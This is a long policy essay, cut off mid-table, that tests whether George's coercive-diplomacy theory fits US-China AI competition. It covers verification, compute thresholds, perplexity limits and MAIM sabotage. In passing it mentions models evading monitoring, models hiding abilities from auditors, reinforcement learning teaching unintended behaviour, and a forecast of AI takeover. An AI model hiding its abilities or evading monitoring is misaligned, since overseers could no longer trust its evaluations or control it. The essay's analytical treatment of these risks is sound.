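# How well Alexander George's theory of coercive diplomacy transfers from Cold War crises to competition over AI

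## What George meant by coercive diplomacy and why it worked over Cuba

Coercive diplomacy is the attempt to make an opponent stop or undo something it has already begun, by backing a demand with a threat and often with an offer. The term comes from Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University who spent much of his career studying how American presidents handle crises. His clearest example of success is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which President John F. Kennedy got the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to remove nuclear missiles from Cuba without a war. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and either may one day want the other to halt or reverse a project. Whether George's theory can help them depends on what it claims and on what Kennedy actually did. Kennedy moved more slowly and offered more than popular accounts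 of the crisis suggest.

George, Hall and Simons compared three crises in the first edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), and George wrote the chapter on Cuba. George and Simons reworked the theory in the second edition (1994) and compared seven crises.

### The idea and its neighbours

In George's definition, the coercer tries to make a threat so credible and so painful that the opponent chooses to comply while it could still fight on. The coercer may use force, but only what George calls exemplary force, which is just enough to show that more will follow. In Laos in April 1961, Kennedy sent that signal by ordering the American "civilian advisers" there to put on their uniforms. Bombing the missile sites in Cuba would have been what the strategist Thomas Schelling called brute force, because it would have aimed to remove the missiles whatever Khrushchev decided.

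Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action that has not begun. Kennedy tried it in September 1962, when he warned publicly that he would not tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba, and it failed. By October the missiles were there, and he turned to coercive diplomacy. George used "blackmail" for the offensive use of threats to make a victim hand over something of value. Schelling used one word, "compellence", for most of what George called coercive diplomacy and blackmail. George rejected the word because he thought it failed to distinguish the defender from the blackmailer and implied that threats alone produce results, leaving no room for persuasion and compromise.

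The line between defence and blackmail is the weakest part of George's scheme. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, points out that the parties will seldom agree on who is defending, and that Hitler's demands of the 1930s closely fit George's model. They were specific and limited, and came with ultimatums and assurances that no more demands would follow. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, recalls a dispute among scholars over American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington saw the threats as protecting Taiwan from attack, while Beijing saw them as forcing China to accept the division of the country. A government that thinks in George's terms should expect its rival to see its defensive threats as blackmail.

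George distinguishes three aims, each harder than the one before: to get the opponent to stop short of its goal, to undo what it has done, or to change its own government. A policy maker must then decide what to demand, whether and how to create a sense of urgency, what punishment to threaten, and what inducement, if any, to offer. George calls these four variables the "empty boxes" of the strategy. The choices depend on one another. A large demand increases the opponent's resistance, so it calls for a bigger threat or a bigger offer. If the demand also exceeds what the coercer really needs, it weakens the coercer's own resolve.

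Coercive diplomacy has four variants, which differ in how a government handles the demand, the deadline and the threat. An ultimatum has a demand, a time limit and a credible threat of punishment. A tacit ultimatum leaves at least one of these implicit. In a gradual turning of the screw, the coercer announces that pressure will rise step by step and sets no deadline. In try-and-see, the loosest variant, the coercer makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits for the reaction before deciding on another.

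### Seven cases, and some larger counts

George and Simons compared seven American attempts, with these results:

| Case | What the United States wanted | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Japan to leave China and give up regional dominance | Undo | Failure |
| Laos, 1961–62 | A ceasefire and a neutral Laos | Stop | Success |
| Cuba, 1962 | The missiles out | Undo | Success |
| Vietnam, 1965 | North Vietnam to end its campaign in the South | Stop | Failure |
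| Nicaragua, 1980s | A different government | Change the government | Ambiguous |
| Libya, 1986 | An end to support for terrorism | Stop | Ambiguous |
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Iraq to withdraw | Undo | Failure |

From these cases they drew eight conditions that favour success. Four mostly describe the coercer: a clear objective, strong motivation, strong leadership, and enough support at home and abroad. They gave more weight to the other four:

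- Asymmetry of motivation: the opponent believes that the coercer cares more about the outcome than it does itself.
- Urgency: the opponent believes that it must answer soon.
- Fear of escalation: the opponent believes that the coercer will otherwise go on to something it cannot accept.
- Clear settlement terms: both sides know exactly what will end the crisis, and how to carry it out and check it.

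Laos and Cuba met all four, while none of the other five cases clearly met more than one. North Vietnam shows how much the demand matters. In 1961–62 the United States asked for a neutral Laos, which the leaders in Hanoi could accept. In 1965 it asked them to give up uniting their country, and limited bombing did not persuade them that Washington wanted the outcome more than they did.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. George defines urgency as a feature of ultimatums alone, so Vietnam, Libya and Nicaragua, which involved no ultimatum, could never have met that condition. Iraq did face an ultimatum, as in effect did Japan after the American oil embargo of 1941, and both chose war. Levy adds that leaders had already chosen coercive diplomacy in all seven cases, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of whatever led them to choose it. George and Simons treat no condition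 as sufficient and hardly any as necessary. Their main finding is that skill can exploit favourable conditions but cannot make up for their absence.

Larger samples put the rate of success between about one in seven and two in five, depending on what counts. Sechser collected 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, each with an explicit demand for some material change. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Sechser did not count partial compliance as success, or cases where the challenger achieved its demand by force after a refusal, as the American-led coalition did in Kuwait. But the list mixes coercive diplomacy with blackmail. Japan appears as a challenger more often than any other state, largely because of the demands it made on its neighbours in the 1930s. Greater strength did not seem to help. Challengers that outspent their targets on arms succeeded 36.2% of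 the time, compared with 59.6% for those that did not. These raw comparisons do not adjust for strong states picking harder fights, but they are consistent with George's emphasis on motivation.

Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, set a stricter test, requiring the target to comply before the coercer turned to full-scale force, and to keep complying. Of 37 Western attempts between 1990 and 2005, five passed, and two were still under way when he wrote. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count ten nuclear threats of this kind since 1945 and judge three of them plausible successes, including Cuba, where they say both sides gained something.

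### Kennedy's four choices

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet preparations for medium-range missiles in western Cuba. The flight might easily not have happened, because a decision on 10 September had kept U-2s away from that part of the island. Intelligence specialists estimated the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. George and colleagues think Kennedy's decision to use that time may have been momentous, because he and nearly all his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike.

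Over several days of argument, Kennedy came round to a naval blockade, which Washington called a quarantine. Everyone in the room saw that a blockade could keep more missiles from arriving but could do nothing directly about those already in Cuba. Kennedy chose it anyway because it let him open the confrontation without firing a shot, and because he believed Khrushchev was a rational man who would retreat once he had time to think and saw that Kennedy was serious. Some of the advisers had studied Soviet behaviour and knew that old Bolshevik doctrine recommended retreat in the face of overwhelming danger.

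Kennedy demanded only that the Soviets remove the missiles, and he refused to use the crisis to overthrow Fidel Castro or drive Soviet influence from Cuba. This limit was a large part of why the United States was more strongly motivated than the Soviet Union. Removing the missiles mattered enormously to Kennedy, who had staked his word on the issue in September, but it threatened no vital Soviet interest. George doubts that Kennedy would have had the resolve to pursue the larger aim.

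Kennedy conveyed urgency only late in the crisis. In his speech of 22 October he announced the quarantine and hinted at further action, but he set no deadline and told Americans to expect many months of sacrifice. He then took a try-and-see approach. He waited for the Organization of American States to approve the quarantine, put it into force only on 24 October, and pulled the line in from 800 miles to 500 to give Moscow a few more hours. Soviet ships stopped or turned back that morning. George suspects that the navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines, several of which it forced to the surface, helped to convince Khrushchev, though he admits that the timing is uncertain. Even then Kennedy let a tanker through unsearched. The first ship the navy boarded, on 26 October, was a Lebanese-registered vessel under Soviet charter, which Kennedy chose because stopping it would not directly affront the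 Soviet Union.

Kennedy had good reason to go so slowly. *Threading the Needle*, a recent article on conventional force in nuclear crises, describes a general dilemma in which putting more pressure on a nuclear rival also raises the risk that the rival escalates. But going slowly also gave the Soviets time, and they worked rapidly on the missile sites all week.

On Saturday 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy feared that he was losing control of events, which pushed him towards the riskier variant of coercive diplomacy. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that unless Moscow committed by the next day to removing the missiles, the United States would remove them itself. Robert Kennedy described this as a statement of fact, not an ultimatum, but it contained a demand, a time limit and a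 threat, and George classes it as a tacit ultimatum. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

The threatened punishment was an air strike, probably followed by an invasion, and the United States had visibly prepared for both. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have gone through with it. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, later said that he would first have recommended tightening the blockade to keep out petroleum, and George thinks that Kennedy would probably not have bombed at once. Khrushchev said he believed the threat. In a speech that December, he recalled receiving reports on the morning of 27 October that the Americans would attack within two or three days. He was defending his own retreat, so he had an interest in saying this. But if his account is true, the alarm reached him before Robert Kennedy's message did, and the military build-up deserves as much credit as the deadline.

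Kennedy also made concessions. In a private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev had asked for a pledge not to invade Cuba. In a public letter the next morning, he also asked for the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy answered the first letter, offered the pledge on conditions, and left Turkey out of the formal bargain. Privately, he let Khrushchev know that the Jupiters would soon go. They were obsolescent, and he had already ordered their removal, so the military loss was slight. But giving them up openly and under pressure would have damaged the United States' standing with its NATO allies.

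Kennedy cared as much about the order of the moves as about how much he would have to concede. His brother told a colleague early on that there would have to be a deal, but that concessions "must come at the end of negotiations, not at the beginning." Kennedy believed that Khrushchev had doubted his nerve since the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and in George's reading, an early offer would have invited much larger demands. The threats reduced the concessions Kennedy had to make but did not eliminate them. Levy notes that documents released since then support George's view of how much Kennedy was willing to concede.

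Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for the air strike, attributed the outcome to phenomenal luck. George grants that luck played a part. But the outcome also owed much to the blockade, which had made the final threat believable, and to Khrushchev getting something real in return for yielding.

### What Washington could not see

Kennedy did all this with poor information about what was in Cuba. On 26 October intelligence reported at least thirty medium-range missiles on the island, but forty-two had arrived. Reconnaissance never located the nuclear warheads.

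The accounts are less consistent about battlefield nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use against an invading army. George and colleagues wrote in 1971 that by the last weekend of the crisis American intelligence had established that Soviet ground units with such weapons guarded the missile sites. In 1994 George and Simons added that Khrushchev had given his commanders in Cuba advance authority to use them if the United States invaded. A Soviet cable that came to light after the Cold War suggests otherwise, at least for the final weekend. In it, on 27 October, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, forbade the commanders to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval. An invasion would have been very dangerous either way, because a unit under attack might have disobeyed Moscow.

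The settlement survived the undercount because the United States could watch the missiles leave. The deal that a Soviet embassy official first suggested on 26 October included inspection by the United Nations. Castro refused to let inspectors in, so American planes photographed the dismantled sites instead. American ships and aircraft also counted the missiles on the decks of the Soviet vessels that carried them home, but no comparable check covered the warheads.

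### George on historical analogy

George concluded from the Cuban crisis, his best case, that coercive diplomacy is extremely hard to carry out, even for a government with military superiority and other advantages. Kennedy had cautioned against generalising from the outcome. In 1994 George and Simons extended this concern to historical analogies in general, which they wrote "can be dangerously misleading". Leaders in a crisis rely on them anyway, and George and Simons thought their study would be worthwhile even if it only discouraged the habit.

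Applied to AI, the warning raises two separate questions. The first is whether the competition between the United States and China resembles the Cuban crisis, in which two governments faced each other over missile sites that a camera could find and that would be ready by a roughly known date. The second is whether George's framework helps to diagnose that competition. The framework could still be useful if the resemblance is poor, because George meant the variables and conditions as things to find out about a new situation and did not claim that they predict how it will end. Vietnam was very different from Cuba, but if Lyndon Johnson's advisers had worked through the variables and conditions honestly in 1965, they would have had reason to ask Hanoi for less or to look for another strategy.

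## Stating a demand whose fulfilment can be seen

In George's theory, a policy maker begins by choosing a demand. Kennedy's demand that the Soviets remove their missiles from Cuba was easy to state, and American planes could photograph the removal. With AI, a government first has to ask whether its policy contains a demand at all.

### Denial, deterrence and coercive diplomacy in AI policy

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the export to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It did not say what China could do to end the restrictions. In George's terms this is denial, because the restrictions are meant to keep China from a goal whatever Beijing decides. Kennedy's blockade was partly denial too, since it kept further missiles out of Cuba, but he attached a demand to it. Washington could do the same with chip controls by saying what China would have to do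 for it to lift them.

Coercive diplomacy starts only when one government tells another to halt or reverse work already under way. A threat against a project that does not yet exist is deterrence. The best-known AI example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

AI work has no event comparable to the unloading of a missile, so it is hard to say when it crosses from one category to the other. Companies test one model while they train the next and plan a third. If Washington warned Beijing not to begin a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, Chinese officials could reply that they had not begun one, or that American companies had begun theirs years ago.

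The second reply would have some force. In 1962 Khrushchev had secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy asked him to restore the situation of a few months earlier. The United States and China are both building AI, so neither can say that the other alone has upset the status quo. If Washington told Beijing to stop while American companies carried on, it would be asking China to give up its place in a race, which comes close to what George meant by blackmail. A mutual halt would be harder to call blackmail, though it would still favour whoever was ahead when it began.

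Beijing also has grounds for doubting American explanations. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, sets out two readings of the 2022 controls. American officials said they were targeting China's military and did not want to hold back its economy. One analyst thought the controls would openly block China from becoming an advanced economic peer, and a semiconductor expert told *The New York Times* that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war. Neither spoke for Beijing, which has more reason to be suspicious than they did. If Washington now asked China to limit its largest AI projects, Chinese leaders could easily see the request as the next step in the same campaign.

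### Why AI progress is hard to observe

American intelligence undercounted the missiles in Cuba, but it knew what a missile site looked like. Much of what makes an AI model capable is software, and a better algorithm has no outward sign. The research group Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials of both the Biden and the Trump administrations said they were surprised.

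Models also improve after pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. This second stage can make a model much more capable without any more pretraining.

Companies may also keep their strongest models unreleased. In December 2026 the American company Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model. Outsiders learned of that lead because the company chose to publish it. A government that judged a rival by its products would have been relying on old information.

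A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. An inspector can watch a company or government delete a model, but neither inspection nor photographs can confirm that no copy survives. George thought it harder to persuade an opponent to undo an action than to stop one, and with AI, undoing is also harder to verify.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) applies this difficulty to MAIM, which depends on each side watching the other's progress. The essay argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to that progress unless a government also tracks algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. Washington might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a sprint to superintelligence, or miss a new design that needed no stockpile. Progress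 could also come too fast for spies to report it in time, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying is also risky because the access that lets a government monitor a rival's work also lets it steal that work.

The essay is about deterrence. Coercive diplomacy requires more of observers, who must establish that a project exists and then that it has stopped. But a government that practises coercive diplomacy can make inspection part of the demand, which gives it an advantage over a government that relies on spies.

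### The trouble with dual use

Inspection works badly for technologies that serve both civil and military ends. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the prospects for arms control depend on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear technology is comparatively easy to inspect because it is confined to a small part of the economy and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call a "dead zone",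 where effective inspection would be too intrusive to accept.

Kot adds that the difficulty depends on the country as well as the technology. The more a government can direct private firms, and the more its civilian and military industries overlap, the less a foreign observer can trust a civilian label. Kot traces this through American policy since the 1990s. At first, Washington approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly strengthen the Chinese military. As Chinese firms and the military became harder to separate, it moved towards restrictions on the whole country. This is a single case, and Kot warns against treating the American picture of China as neutral. Still, the argument explains why a demand that China keep its AI civilian would achieve little, because Washington could not recognise compliance and would probably not believe in it.

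Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders can verify. These marks could help observers identify a declared military system, but not detect an army secretly using an ordinary commercial model. They would also be of little help with superintelligence, which would be dangerous whoever built it.

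### The dispute over a yardstick

A government might avoid the question of use by demanding that a rival not develop AI beyond a stated level of capability. In late 2026 the leading American AI companies were debating how to state such a limit for themselves. Companies that want to restrain one another have an easier task than a government facing a rival, but they also need a measure of capability that all parties accept.

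On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers compare AI models by perplexity. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that they should do so because progress in AI comes mainly from better prediction of text. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. To score a model, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The result is called log-perplexity, or loss. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

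Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, its 2022 model, to under 0.8 for its newest models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He did not say where the first limit should be. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly backed the idea and wrote that shared limits would help keep AI safe and under control.

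Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number, but labs cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one lab cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their models score 1.0 and 0.8 per token. That gap is as large as OpenAI's entire improvement since GPT-3.5, yet it comes only from how the text is cut. Testers can avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also need a shared text, because OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code.

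Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarised them in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

The first problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Developers could also change their training in ways that raise their models' loss without making them weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would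 push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier because flawed training exercises can teach a model to behave in ways nobody intended.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. The others are a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These come closer to what a worried government cares about, but they are harder to check from outside, since a company would have to hand over the finished model or open its research records.

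Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a developer could cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity. It could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model would give every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones may exist, so Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data and to test whether a model is hiding abilities. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, so a company that later broke it could catch up very quickly.

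They still support the proposal, because a flawed standard would gain time and others could improve it. That is a good argument for a voluntary agreement among companies, but a weaker one for a demand backed by a threat. If China's compliance depends on how an auditor interprets an unusual training method, Washington might have to decide whether to carry out its threat over a technical disagreement.

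### What inspectors can count

Hardware offers the best hope for a demand whose fulfilment can be seen. Only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines they use. Large data centres take months or years to build, need their own power supply and show up in satellite images. A government that cannot see a rival's algorithms can still estimate how many chips the rival has and where most of them are. A limit on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, therefore looks like the natural demand. Governments have already used compute thresholds. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

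A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to train an equally capable model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates from models' test scores that the compute needed falls roughly sixfold a year. If that continues, training a model to a level of capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

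Inspectors would have fewer chips to find each year. Suppose that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 of 2022 achieves in training, and that the developer wants to finish in 100 days. Today the job would take about 29,000 chips, which draw some 40 megawatts with their cooling. It would take about 4,800 chips in a year and about 800 in two years. Those 800 would draw little more than one megawatt and fit in an ordinary commercial building. To keep the same model out of reach, the two governments would have to halve the limit about every four and a half months.

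The result depends heavily on the sixfold rate, which is an estimate. At threefold a year, the same model would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, and at tenfold it would need only 10²⁴. Recent signs point towards the faster end of that range. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, though more computing power may explain part of the acceleration.

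A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less compute than that, and many with far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. A commenter replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's models, not all, and that the very strongest may have used more.

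Kaplan still considers compute possibly the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments and for running AI agents, as well as for the final training run. A limit on the total number of chips a rival may operate is therefore more promising than a limit on any single run, although it would also restrict more civilian work.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early that year that laws assumed capability comes from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while answering. His suggestion that pretraining might be hitting a wall has not held up, given the acceleration at OpenAI, but his warning about the laws still holds, because a chip that inspectors saw answering customers' questions could also be making a model more capable.

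Inspectors inside a company could learn much more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access that its own risk teams have. They would monitor how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its compute. They could notice a secret project or a sudden jump in automated research, which no satellite could. But this access is voluntary and covers only Anthropic. A Chinese laboratory that admitted American officials on the same terms would be showing them how to copy its work, as would an American laboratory that admitted Chinese officials.

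### Four demands compared

| Demand | Is it clear? | Can the other side see compliance? | What does it cost the opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the missiles | Yes | Mostly: the missiles, but not the warheads | Prestige and a military gain, but no vital interest |
| Build no superintelligence | No: nobody has an agreed test | Hardly, until it is too late | Possibly everything, if its leaders expect superintelligence to decide the contest |
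| Stay under a compute limit | Yes, but the number must keep falling | At large sites, and less well each year | Civilian as well as military progress |
| Declare large data centres and admit inspectors | Yes | Yes at declared sites; small or hidden ones may escape | Secrecy, but no immediate loss of capability |

An opponent's willingness to give up superintelligence depends on what its leaders believe about it. Leaders who expect it to bring permanent dominance would resist almost any threat. If they came to think that nobody could control it, they might give it up gladly, provided they could be sure their rival had done the same. But compliance is so hard to verify that they could not be sure.

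Admitting inspectors is the easiest of the three AI demands to check, but it falls far short of what Washington or Beijing would want. Kennedy wanted the missiles removed and could see them leave, whereas a country could declare every data centre, admit every inspector and still continue its most dangerous AI project in full view. Inspection would give the other side knowledge and some warning, but that side would still need to make a second demand about what must stop.

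Beijing would also lose more secrecy through inspection than Washington would. AI Frontiers judges that Chinese intelligence can spy more easily on American laboratories, where security is lax, than American intelligence can spy in China, although many Chinese firms publish their models for anyone to examine. Beijing could therefore reasonably ask for something in return.

For either government, George's preference for limited demands and clear settlement terms rules out an open-ended demand to stop pursuing superintelligence. A better demand would name particular large sites and the work that must pause there, require the other side to declare its remaining chips, and specify what inspectors may examine. It would also set a date for revising any numerical limit, since the figure will soon be out of date. The government making the demand should be ready to accept the same inspections at home,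 because otherwise its rival will see the demand as blackmail. It should not threaten force to obtain something inspectors could never confirm, such as the deletion of every copy of a model, because even an opponent that complied fully could not prove that it had.

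## Setting a deadline and a threat when timing and stakes are unknown

On the last Saturday of the Cuban crisis, Kennedy gave Khrushchev a day to answer. Both men could see why, because the missile sites were nearly finished and American forces were massing in the southern states. George and Simons think a government conveys urgency best when it feels that urgency itself, and by then Kennedy did. They also stress the "image of war", arguing that leaders try harder to avoid a war the more horrible they imagine it to be. Kennedy and Khrushchev both pictured nuclear war. In 1965 Johnson's advisers expected American power to make Hanoi back down, and Hanoi expected to win, so the prospect of war deterred neither side.

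A government that wanted a rival to halt an AI project could not count on a deadline or a threat to work, because nobody knows when it would be too late to halt the project and the two sides do not agree on what losing would mean.

### A deadline built on forecasts

The coercer might base its deadline on forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, since this automation could turn a short lead into a long one. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reported that the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat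 more confident.

The confidence lasted less than three months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, an outcome to which even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would arrive before 2029. By 10 November everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

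A government that relied on Kokotajlo's August forecast would have thought it had more than two years. Three months later, the methods in the new update gave dates from February 2027 to mid 2028, so the government might have had between three months and a year and a half left.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that the public, AI researchers and even superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had mostly underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. But a government cannot assume that everything will come early, because Todd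 also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

Experts disagree even about the existing evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others remained sceptical.

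A coercer can always set its own deadline. The coalition against Iraq chose 15 January 1991, but George and Simons are not sure that Saddam Hussein ever saw it as urgent. With AI, the target also learns from a deadline how long it has to hold out. Washington might tell Beijing, for example, that it needs an answer by June because July may be too late.

### No shared picture of losing

Some American strategists think that losing would be final. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Others doubt that winning would be so decisive. A Lawfare essay predicts a contest with no finish line and little reward for a temporary lead, because AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*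 recommends that the United States train for a marathon, won by the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy.

Chinese experts seem closer to this second view. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, most reports suggest that these experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. An official in Beijing who thinks this way would find it hard to believe that Washington would risk a war over one training run.

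Coercive diplomacy would become even harder if both governments believed in a decisive first-mover advantage. George and Simons argue that it could work over Laos and Cuba because neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev saw the conflict as close to zero-sum. A coercer can shift the balance of motivation in its favor by asking for something the opponent can give up, or by offering something in return. Neither method helps much if both governments expect AI to determine which country dominates the other. Each would regard a halt by its rival as essential but its own as fatal. Washington would therefore have reason to carry out its threat, but Beijing would also have reason to defy it, since no offer could make up for subjugation.

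An asymmetry of motivation might still exist in competition over AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the case for threatening sabotage as two claims, that China would rather risk war than be dominated and that the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight. If both are true, motivation in George's sense favours whichever side is behind, because that side fears for its survival while the leader stands to lose only its lead. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if the leader sees the stakes the same way, and Wildeford and Delaney note that Washington may not want to give up a bid for dominance.

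Losing control of AI threatens both countries, so fear of it could in principle work as fear of nuclear war did in 1962. Hendrycks and colleagues are not hopeful that it will. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but they fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of catastrophe above one in ten rather than fall behind.

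### What MAIM threatens and what it demands

Hendrycks and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to adapt Cold War threats to AI. In their account of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state fears a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival may lose control of it, or may keep control and dominate everyone else. States will therefore disable such a project before it succeeds. They can escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, with wider hostilities as a last resort.

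Hendrycks and colleagues think that large AI projects are already so exposed that this standoff exists by default. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell one another what would provoke each step of escalation, to build data centres far from cities and to avoid fortifying them. They model the last proposal on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and want states to use the time to develop verification.

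Most of this proposal is deterrence, since it warns a rival not to bid for dominance. The coercive part is the demand for transparency. According to the proposal, the threat of sabotage "gives states the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals", such as inspections, so a state that had kept its data centres closed would have to open them. By George's definitions, this demand is coercive diplomacy if it is meant to stop a dangerous project already under way. If there is no such project, it comes closer to blackmail, because the target is giving up valuable secrets under threat. Limited sabotage intended to persuade a rival to stop would also be coercive, while sabotage that only wrecked the project would be denial.

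### The case against MAIM, and the replies

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the deterrent against seven conditions. The institute wants to prevent the development of AI smarter than people, so it has no objection in principle to threatening data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this and other criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

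| Condition | MIRI's verdict on MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful: a state can creep up on it in small steps | Fully automated AI research is a specific activity, and states can add earlier lines |
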